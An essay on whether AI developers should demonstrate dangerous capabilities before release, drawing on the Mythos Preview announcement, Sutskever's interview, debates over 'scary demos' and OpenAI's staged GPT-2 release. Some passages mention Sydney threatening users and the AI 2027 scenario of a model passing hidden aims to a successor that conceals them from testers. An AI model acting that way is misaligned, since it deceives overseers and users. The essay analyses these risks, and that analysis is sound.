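# Showing AI Capabilities Before Release to Prompt a Government and Public Response

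## What a pre-release demonstration is and how it is meant to work

A pre-release demonstration shows the public or chosen viewers what an AI system can do before the system is generally available. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a model so skilled at breaking into software that the company did not plan to release it generally. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model, Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

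Some AI developers and researchers show a dangerous ability early in the hope that governments and citizens will react before anybody misuses it. Anthropic stated a narrower aim in April, when it gave the model to a group of companies so that they could repair their software before similar models spread. To outsiders, a demonstration meant to provoke a response looks much like one that merely comes before a response, and commentators often confuse the two.

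Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic announced it in a capability preview, in which a developer tells the public about an unreleased model and gives examples of what it does, with or without access for selected users. The company also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The card was 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

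In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between the steps to watch for harm. Roughly 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In iterative deployment, a developer applies the same approach to a series of models, releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. In a straight shot, a developer builds a very powerful system without releasing weaker products on the way.

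A warning shot is a real event that does limited harm and reveals a larger danger. A demonstration in which nobody gets hurt does not strictly fit this definition, but writers use the term for it anyway. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call Mythos a warning shot, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its research questions how to set up "controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots". Political scientists use a related term, "focusing event", for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda.

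### Four forms of demonstration

The most familiar form is the public preview, which anyone can read. The developer picks the examples, so readers see the system's best results but don't learn how often it failed.

In a closed showing, the developer shows the results to officials privately. Anthropic disclosed that it had been in discussions with US officials about what Mythos could do in attack and defence. Officials can ask questions and see details that would be dangerous to publish. Other people don't know what the officials saw, so they can't judge whether the officials' reaction is proportionate.

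For a published test result, someone runs the system on set tasks and reports the scores. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute is a government body with no model to sell. Because it has tested AI systems for these skills since 2023, it could also show how much the model had improved on earlier ones, which a developer's hand-picked examples cannot do.

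Finally, a developer can announce a finding but withhold the evidence, usually because the evidence would help attackers. Many of the flaws that Mythos found were zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. For many of the unrepaired ones, Anthropic withheld the details and published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A match would prove that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that its contents were correct. Until the details are published, readers have to take the developer's word.

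Each of the four forms can demonstrate either ability or misbehaviour. A demonstration of ability shows what a system can do when asked, such as breaking into a server. A demonstration of misbehaviour shows misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want. Doubters respond to the two differently. They ask whether an ability would work outside the laboratory, and a repaired flaw in real software largely answers that question. With misbehaviour, they ask whether the testers designed the situation to produce it, or they treat it as a fault that engineers will soon fix. The essayist Gwern complained of such reactions to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023, in a passage that a commenter quotes under Holly Elmore's *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact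 or observation". Since nothing terrible has happened yet, viewers can disagree about whether they have seen a narrow escape or a minor bug.

The remedies differ too. Officials who worry about what a model can do can limit who gets it or help defenders prepare. Neither step does much about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

### The chain of steps

For a demonstration to work as its makers hope, six things have to happen. The right people must see it, believe it, and judge it important enough to set something else aside. They must also have a workable measure available and adopt it, and the measure must fit the danger.

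The process can still fail after a demonstration convinces officials. The officials Mythos convinced had no law to apply. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House with no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for deciding when to do so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

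The step people most easily forget is checking that the response fits the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because companies could use private access to find and repair flaws, and a few weeks' notice might have been enough. A few weeks would help little against a model that helps people make biological weapons, since vaccines, protective equipment and sturdier buildings take far longer to put in place. A government also cannot recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it.

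People also disagree about what response would be appropriate. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, written by people who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, makes "backlash" against that development a condition of success. By that standard, a demonstration that leads companies to patch their software and governments to buy more AI for defence has failed, even if every flaw is repaired. Someone who mainly fears hackers would consider the same outcome a success.

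The chance that every step in the chain succeeds is discouragingly low. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did.

| Step | Nothing prepared | Measure prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The right people see it | 90% | 90% |
| They believe it | 80% | 80% |
| They judge it important | 80% | 80% |
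| A workable measure is to hand | 60% | 95% |
| They adopt it | 60% | 70% |
| The measure fits the danger | 70% | 85% |
| All six together | 15% | 33% |

Every step in the middle column is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole process still fails about six times in seven. Preparation more than doubles the chance of success because it helps at three steps: the measure already exists, officials have had time to get used to it, and specialists have had time to find its faults. Improving the demonstration helps less. Even if everyone who mattered saw it, believed it and took it seriously, the chance of success with nothing prepared would be only 25% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7).

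Different invented numbers would give a different ranking, and multiplying probabilities in this way is rightly distrusted. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, even things that later happened. A common mistake is to forget that the probabilities are conditional. If officials have already believed a demonstration and ranked it as urgent, they are probably keener to act than they seemed beforehand, so the later probabilities should be higher. Some steps can also be skipped, since a nervous minister may act on a rumour. The table shows fairly well where the strategy can fail, but it is a poor way to forecast any particular case.

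### Windows and ready proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of why the fourth step matters so much. He based it on interviews in the 1980s with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon described three largely separate "streams" and rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask their staff for options and choose the best. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to the next. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work up proposals. The politics stream determines whether those in power have the motive and the opportunity to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a "window of opportunity", but most windows close before anyone uses them.

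The streams move at very different speeds. Attention can shift in a day, but a proposal has to survive a long process that Kingdon called softening, in which specialists and politicians ask whether it would work, whether it conflicts with their values, what it costs, and whether the public and elected officials would accept it. A developer who gives two months' notice of a dangerous model therefore leaves enough time to adopt an existing proposal, but probably not enough to develop a new one. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution already exists. If so, the table understates the value of preparation, because having a measure ready would also make officials more willing to treat the problem as important.

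Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts how two other political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explain why policy changes little in quieter times. They argue that in many fields a stable "policy monopoly" controls both how people define an issue and who gets a hearing, and policy stands still for years until the monopoly breaks down.

Thomas Birkland has long studied the events that disturb this calm. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents and finds that most of them changed the dominant issues on the agenda. Policy does not always change as a result, and when it does, the change may have little to do with the event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers carried weapons through weak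 airport checks and entered unlocked cockpits, but the most immediate legislative result was the Patriot Act, a set of criminal-justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks did not start until more than a year afterwards. Proposals that are ready when an event occurs can be adopted whether or not they fit the problem, and a developer who prompts legislation with a demonstration has no control over whose proposal is adopted.

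*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should avoid overregulating now while building the knowledge and legal powers to regulate competently later. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want a larger staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. They want it to develop tests for open-source models before a frightening one appears, because officials without tests may see a ban as their only choice.

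A planned demonstration probably doesn't qualify as a focusing event. Birkland reserves the term for rare events that harm or threaten to harm a particular community, that officials and the public learn of at the same time, and that the main players could not have planned for their own advantage. The developer picks the date of a capability demonstration, and officials often learn of it before the public does, since they may have had a private briefing. A demonstration is more like what Kingdon called a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Such symbols make a worry people already have more concrete, but they rarely create a new one. Drawing on activism, Elmore argues similarly in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that an event alarms only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. If so, a demonstration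 should have the most effect on people who are already somewhat worried, and very little on those who are indifferent.

### Why "the preview came first" proves little

When a government changes course after a preview, the preview may have caused the change, but the order of events cannot establish that. Observers readily credit the preview anyway. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, repeats a remark by someone from the national security world, "No one cared about AI until Mythos", and calls it fundamentally true.

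The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how the order of events can mislead people about causes. Birkland cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the nuclear option in the United States was already "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident. Congress had broken up the old promotional arrangements, and nuclear power's image had worsened. The number of planned plants fell sharply after the accident, and many people believe that it caused the industry's collapse, but it may have hastened a decline that had already begun.

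Other pressures could also have pushed the White House towards regulation when Mythos arrived. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* pointed to voters who feared for their jobs and blamed data centres for rising energy costs. The preview and the government's response may also share a cause. The AI Security Institute found that AI systems' hacking skills were already improving rapidly before Mythos, so some officials may have been reacting to that trend when the preview prompted them to act. A developer can also time a preview to suit a policy debate that is already under way, in which case the debate influences the preview too.

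Mythos explains what the bank meeting was about better than it explains why so many bank chiefs were in Washington. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said that the bankers "were in town for meetings that day" anyway, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The closed showing probably did more to bring about the meeting than the public one, since officials had already been talking to Anthropic and the meeting took place on the day of the announcement.

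There is better evidence of a demonstration's influence than the order of events. Drafts and diaries can show whether officials had planned a measure before they saw the demonstration. The measure's content also helps, since a rule about software flaws points to Mythos more clearly than a rule about data centres would. One can also compare governments that received a briefing with similar ones that did not. Officials' own explanations are the easiest evidence to find, but they deserve some caution because a politician who reverses a position has an interest in saying that events left no choice.

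## The argument for showing powerful AI early, and the alternatives

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever made a short case for showing powerful AI early. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company trying to build an AI far more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he had changed his mind over the past year and now thought it more important for developers to release AI gradually and in advance.

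The argument begins with how hard it is to imagine AI that doesn't exist yet. Sutskever compares it to talking about being old and frail. You can try to picture it, but then you return to a life where it isn't true. He believes most people who work on AI have the same trouble, because future systems will differ so much from the ones they see every day. He also thinks the whole problem with advanced AI is its power, which would mean that people can't think well about the problem unless they can picture that power.

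Sutskever's advice is "You've got to be showing the thing", because he thinks essays don't help much. People who read that AI will one day do something find the essay interesting, but he calls the experience of seeing an AI do it "incomparable".

Sutskever also predicted that as AI became more visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to do something about it. He expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken a small first step. He said AI systems still made so many mistakes that they didn't feel powerful even to the people building them. Once that changed, he predicted, AI companies would become "much more paranoid" and approach safety very differently.

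There is some support for the claim that warnings alone are not enough. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) quotes US Representative Ted Lieu, who told Politico that he could not legislate just because people said they were scared of frontier models. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said. But Lieu is only one legislator, and a good test report might provide the evidence he asked for just as well as a live demonstration.

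The prediction about companies supports the argument less than it seems to, because a company's staff see a new model before anyone else and could become paranoid without showing it to outsiders. Only the prediction about governments and the public gives a reason to show AI outside the company, and that prediction is just that they will want to act. It covers the first three of the six steps in the previous section and leaves out everything about the measure itself.

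Sutskever was also talking about deploying AI that people can use, rather than previewing models they can't. For most of its readers, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was like an essay about AI, and by Sutskever's reasoning it should have moved them far less than an hour with the model would have. The companies that received access, and any officials who watched the model work, had something closer to the direct experience he had in mind. His argument therefore supports releasing weaker systems along the way more strongly than it supports announcing a strong one without releasing it.

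### The plan that the argument qualifies

SSI began with the opposite plan. Its website, as quoted by Fortune (2025), describes "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". The reason given at the time, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, was that the company would escape both the pressures of running a complicated product and the "competitive rat race".

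Sutskever still saw merit in that plan in November 2025, because a company that sells nothing can concentrate on research and come out when it is ready, without the difficult trade-offs needed to keep up with competitors in selling products. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan could change because powerful AI might take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in the best AI being out in the world where it affects people. On the second point, he said only that his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

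Sutskever said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the two approaches differ only in what the company releases first. He imagines something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and quick but knowing little, that would learn its various jobs after release. The public would still get time to adapt, but to a system that was already very powerful.

Patel offered a different argument for gradual release, which may be better than Sutskever's argument about imagination. He could think of no other engineering discipline that made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Unlike Sutskever's argument, this one doesn't depend on politicians noticing. But it assumes that failures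 are visible and that society survives them, which is true of software bugs and plane crashes but might not be true of a very powerful AI.

A year after the interview, SSI had shown the public nothing. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one SSI investor expected a first model within days, and that others were believed to be pressing Sutskever for signs of progress. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, reported that as of 26 November the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. It put the chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 at 3%.

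This is consistent with Sutskever's hedge and doesn't refute his argument, since SSI may have nothing worth showing yet. But the investors' reported impatience suggests that giving up products does not free a company from commercial pressure. SSI has raised about $8 billion, and its investors presumably want something in return.

### "Sufficiently Scary Demos"

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI strategy and generally favours a worldwide halt to frontier development, proposes a more ambitious version of the idea. He hopes for "Sufficiently Scary Demos", which would be so frightening that national leaders would act without having to follow an abstract argument.

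Arnold bases this view on what a halt would require. Governments would have to gather the specialised chips that train AI in places inspectors can monitor. Slow, supervised development under international control would need the same thing, so he doubts it would be much easier to achieve. He can't see governments doing either until their leaders take AI far more seriously. He expects demonstrations to get scarier as AI improves, and thinks campaigners should argue for treaties now so that one is ready when a leader becomes frightened. Kingdon's account of policy windows, described in the previous section, supports that advice.

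The discussion of Arnold's idea produced three conditions for such a demonstration. It should involve something that could plainly threaten particular leaders of several countries at once, so that they feel personally threatened. It should not get anyone imprisoned, so it has to be more like a very good prank than an attack. And it should depend as little as possible on general intelligence, relying mostly on a powerful but narrow ability, with just enough self-direction to show why a government couldn't treat the system as an ordinary weapon.

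These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A threat harmless enough to be legal will look like a stunt to many leaders. A narrow ability is safer to build, but the narrower it is, the more natural it is for a government to respond by restricting that one tool or ordering its own. Mythos Preview clearly met only the second condition. It alarmed banks and software companies more than it threatened any particular leader, and its skill at hacking came from a general-purpose model.

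When critics say that past frightening demonstrations changed few minds, supporters reply that the ones that failed to convince people were too weak. In their analogy, someone who has never seen a gun follows an explanation of gunpowder's chemistry and looks at the blueprints, but laughs at the idea that a small lump of metal could hurt them from across a field. Seeing an apple shot out of their own hand would convince them.

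The story is vivid, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A gun's full danger can be shown in a second, whereas people who worry about AI mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet, and no present system can provide an equivalent demonstration. The claim is also difficult to test, because if a demonstration doesn't prompt a response, supporters can say it was too weak. Critics often say that nothing ever surprises sceptics, which is about as hard to disprove.

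A more practical suggestion is to agree beforehand on what a demonstration would mean. Campaigners would describe it to a politician before anyone could carry it out, and ask whether its success would require action. Even a loose answer would help, because the politician would then find it awkward to dismiss the result as a minor bug. Politicians do break promises, and a published list of alarming feats would also give ambitious developers something to aim for. This still seems the most useful idea in the debate, because it costs almost nothing and addresses viewers who believe what they saw but decide that it doesn't matter.

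A frightened leader may still go ahead with developing advanced AI. One participant in the debate pointed out that most people in power are over fifty, and that advanced AI might produce medicine that keeps them alive. Such people might privately accept a one-in-five risk of catastrophe and tell themselves they were acting out of patriotism. They might sign a treaty banning private projects, then continue government ones, secretly or openly. Another participant replied that ordinary people would refuse even a 5% risk of destroying the world, because the idea horrifies them. Nobody had evidence about how leaders in particular would choose.

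The worry is reasonable even without the speculation about immortality. A demonstration that convinces a leader that AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful enough to be worth having. Some of the same participants thought the most likely frightening event was an AI copying itself across the internet outside anyone's control, and one feared that this would make companies race harder. Arnold dislikes the plan in which a safety-minded company races to the front and then uses its lead to give frightening demonstrations. He argues that while the company is racing, it has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its next model is safe enough.

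### Four alternatives

A developer with a dangerous new model has several alternatives to staging a demonstration. These alternatives differ in what outsiders learn, who learns it, and how soon.

| Approach | What people learn | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release demonstration | Selected results, sometimes with access for a few users | The public or chosen viewers | Before general release |
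| Iterative deployment | How each of a series of stronger systems behaves in use | Anyone who uses them | At each release |
| Private reporting | Test results and details of dangerous abilities | Government, and companies that can help defend | Before the public |
| Full public release | Whatever users can discover in the strongest system | Everyone, including attackers and rivals | As soon as the system is ready |
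| Silence | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Staff only | At launch, if ever |

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's stated policy, and Patel described Anthropic and similar companies as thinking the same way. Under this approach, people learn about AI by using it, as Sutskever recommends, and each release is a small enough step that a mistake should be fixable.

But getting used to AI may keep people from becoming alarmed by it. "We get used to things pretty fast," Sutskever remarked at the start of the same interview, about the enormous sums that companies were investing. A public that has adapted to nine models in a row may not be alarmed by the tenth. Sutskever's argument conflates helping society adjust with getting governments to intervene, and iterative deployment suits the first aim much better than the second.

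Private reporting takes its method from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar system for dangerous AI abilities in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. A "finder", such as a company employee, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report the ability to a coordinating office. The office would judge how serious the ability is and pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

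The proposal describes specific measures defenders could take. A government could order tests of other models of similar size to find out whether they have the same ability. It could use the model to find and repair weak points in the electricity grid, or ask companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Developers could restrict access to the model or pause its development. These measures belong to the fourth step in the chain, which most arguments for demonstrations don't cover.

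The system would be cheap. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The memo proposed putting the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, because an executive order already required developers to send that agency some of their test results. It warned that the next administration might overturn this requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

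Private reporting gives defenders a head start, but it also makes it easier for officials to do nothing, because voters don't find out if a minister ignores a report. The scheme also works badly for reports of AI misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for risks specific to AI, such as models that deceive people or act on their own, so the coordinator might have no agency to send such a report to. A public demonstration at least lets people ask who is responsible.

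A developer can give selected companies access to a model and only describe it to the public, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The companies could use the model for defense, and the publicity made it harder for officials to ignore its capabilities.

Full public release shows the most about what an AI can do. The June 2026 post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that release lets outsiders find out what a model can do, spreads the most capable AI among many people, and gives safety researchers and defenders better tools. Its author guesses that limited access, like Glasswing's, misses most of these benefits. This is close to Sutskever's view that people need to see the AI itself, not a description of it.

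The drawbacks are also the largest. The author accepts that holding back a dangerous model probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear and suspects that delay does more harm than good in the long run because it leaves society less prepared. A second drawback, which may be greater, is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research, or copy some of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Safeguards might block some of this, and Anthropic has begun to try.

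Few people openly defend saying nothing until launch, but it is what companies do by default. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, sets out the case against it in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). The group points out that a car or a toy mostly endangers the people who buy it, so testing before sale makes sense, whereas a powerful AI can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the system might pursue aims of its own during training or internal use. If the company keeps the system secret, the public bears these risks without knowing about them.

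Public ignorance of an AI capability can itself be harmful. If people don't know that a company has software that makes photorealistic pictures of any scene, they won't know to distrust pictures, and the first person to misuse the software will fool them. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, because a thief is less likely to look for something that nobody has mentioned. It wants companies to publish their rules for deciding when to disclose a dangerous ability, not to announce every ability immediately. It also wants them to protect employees who reveal that the company broke those rules.

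### What a demonstration tells rivals

When a company shows what its system can do, other developers also learn that it is possible. Patel suggested to Sutskever that once one company released a product based on a better approach, everyone else would see how to build it. Sutskever thought the method wouldn't be clear, but it would be clear "that something different is possible, and that is information". Others would then try to work out the method. They were discussing a finished product, but a convincing preview would reveal the same thing.

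Knowing that a goal is reachable can save a research team years of doubt about whether to try, but it can also help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only while hostile groups don't know that an ability exists, or know about it but lack access to a system that has it. Even a social media post can alert those groups that the ability exists. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how much time defenders lose after a leak. In at least one suggestive case, outsiders copied OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 while the company was still withholding the full version.

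The best reply is that the objection counts against public demonstrations but gives little support to silence. Suppose a company builds a model that can break into widely used software, and a rival will build a similar one in 40 weeks and let anyone use it. If the first company says nothing, defenders learn of the danger only when the attacks begin and have no time to prepare. If it demonstrates the model publicly, the rival hurries and finishes in 30 weeks instead of 40, but defenders have those 30 weeks to prepare.

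Private reporting might give defenders even more time. If the secret holds, the rival takes the full 40 weeks, and the defenders who received the report can use all of them, while the others get none. If the report reaches three-quarters of defenders, the average across all defenders is 30 weeks (0.75 × 40), the same as with a public demonstration. If it reaches fewer, the public demonstration gives more time on average.

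Whether a private or public warning works better therefore depends on how many people have to act. A company could privately warn a handful of DNA suppliers about a biological danger, while publicity would mainly help attackers. Software flaws affect so many organisations that it would be hard to reach three-quarters of them privately, although a few large companies can repair programs that everyone else uses. A company can also do both, first briefing those who most need the time and then telling everyone else.

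The more surprising a demonstration is, the more it reveals to rivals. AI hacking was already improving rapidly before Mythos Preview, so competent rivals could see where the trend was heading and probably learned fairly little from the announcement. They would learn far more from a demonstration of AI that used a new method to learn as efficiently as people do, which is roughly what SSI is after. But the public would also gain the most from a demonstration in that case, because people can't prepare for a breakthrough they don't expect. A developer can show the results while keeping the method secret, but Sutskever's remark suggests that the results alone would prompt others to search for it.

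The example also counts only weeks of preparation against a particular attack. Someone who mainly fears that companies are racing towards AI that nobody can control would regard the rival's ten-week gain as a harm in itself, however well the software companies used their 30 weeks. They would think a public demonstration justified only if it led governments to slow the race by more than the demonstration sped it up. That condition is much harder to meet, though private reporting meets it more easily than a public demonstration does.

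### The gap between what companies have and what the public can use

The other objection comes from people who want the public to see more. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that companies that show a model without releasing it widen the gap between the AI available inside the company and outside it. It advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

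A company may let its staff use a finished model for research that helps create a stronger one. The stronger model can then do the same, and the company eventually releases one of the series. If a model doing this research is secretly misaligned, or secretly loyal to a few people at the top of the company, it may pass its aims on to its successor. The released model could then be capable enough to hide those aims from its testers, so checks just before release would come too late.

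The post gives the example of AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which an AI takes over a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor before the end of the year. Only the company and a few senior officials see this happen, because the public is using models that are months behind. A scenario isn't proof, but this one illustrates a weakness in pre-release demonstrations. People who have seen a preview of one model may think they know what the company has, when its staff are already working with the next one.

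Mythos Preview is an example of such a gap. According to the post, Anthropic began using a version of the model internally on 24 February 2026. Staff had access for six weeks before the announcement in April and 15 weeks before the public could use anything comparable in June. The author tentatively thinks that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, since it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

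Defenders of demonstrations can reply that the decision to hold the model back created this gap, and the preview told people about it. If Anthropic had held the model back and said nothing, the public would have remained unaware for 15 weeks instead of six. But this reply fails if being able to announce a model makes a company more comfortable holding it back. A company that can win attention, customers and a reputation for caution with a preview has less reason to hurry the release, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered here.

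It also matters whether a pre-release demonstration comes before or after a company's staff start using the model widely. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before that point, and to forecast them before training the model. A demonstration then would reach officials while they could still ask for limits on internal use. One that comes six weeks later could still help companies repair their software, but by then the model may have done six weeks of research on its successor. The post goes further, saying that it would be best to release any model able to automate most AI research publicly before using it for that research. That would end the developer's period of exclusive use, but it would also let every rival use the model for its own research.

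The author accepts one possible argument for delay. Holding back a public release might be a first step towards restricting internal use and development, because a government that learns to control release may go on to control those too. It might also overreach, or never go beyond controlling release. The author asks anyone relying on this argument to at least admit it to themselves. A developer that stages a demonstration in the hope of slowing AI down could be asked to be equally candid. If it keeps using the model at full speed while the public watches, it is asking governments for restraint that it has not shown itself.

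## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld to start a debate

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published samples of text from a new language model, GPT-2, but withheld the model. The company had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, the model could continue it for a page or more in the same style.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen the samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

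OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, spam and online abuse, or to impersonate others. It therefore released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but not the full model, the training data or the training code. It also let a few news outlets try a demo, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

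In its post, OpenAI said it hoped AI researchers would discuss when to hold back risky work, as biologists and security specialists already did. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also asked governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress, and suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse. The seven people who wrote the post included Ilya Sutskever and three future founders of Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview seven years later.

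### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The larger versions wrote more coherent text.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | First research report and a template contract for sharing models |
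| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report |

The February announcement contained no such timetable. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it introduced the term "staged release" in May. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the staged release as a choice made from the start. That may have been the intention, but critics in February were responding to what looked like a plain refusal.

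OpenAI released the medium model in May partly because it believed many groups could already train something similar. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its staged release to give the field a complete test case. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by Stanford researchers, says OpenAI had hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

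### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four research groups early access. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed the model's news stories. For their first survey, a person picked the most readable of the stories GPT-2 had generated from the opening of a real New York Times article. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. For the two larger models, the share was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, 72% found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's.

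The second survey had no human editor. Software cleaned up 300 stories from each of the three larger models, and every story began with the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up each person's ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between the top two was not statistically significant. A score of 6.91 is equivalent to roughly 3 out of 4 on each question.

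One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others who spotted errors explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said the author might not be human.

OpenAI said the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 made it more inclined to release the largest model. This reasoning is sound but limited, because the comparison was with a model OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. In a staged release, each step raises the baseline for the next, so a developer can approve a series of small increases without ever assessing the total increase.

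OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% or more. If a website received a million posts and 1% were machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of those 10,000 posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

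An attacker could make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on a chosen kind of text. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76%. Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary. An existing detector missed most of the resulting propaganda but almost never flagged human writing, so investigators would have reason to suspect an account if even one or two in a hundred of its posts were flagged.

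OpenAI's staff monitored forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that the staff found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement.

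In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company admitted that it could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing. The monitoring also could not show that the full model was harmless, because the public did not have it during that period.

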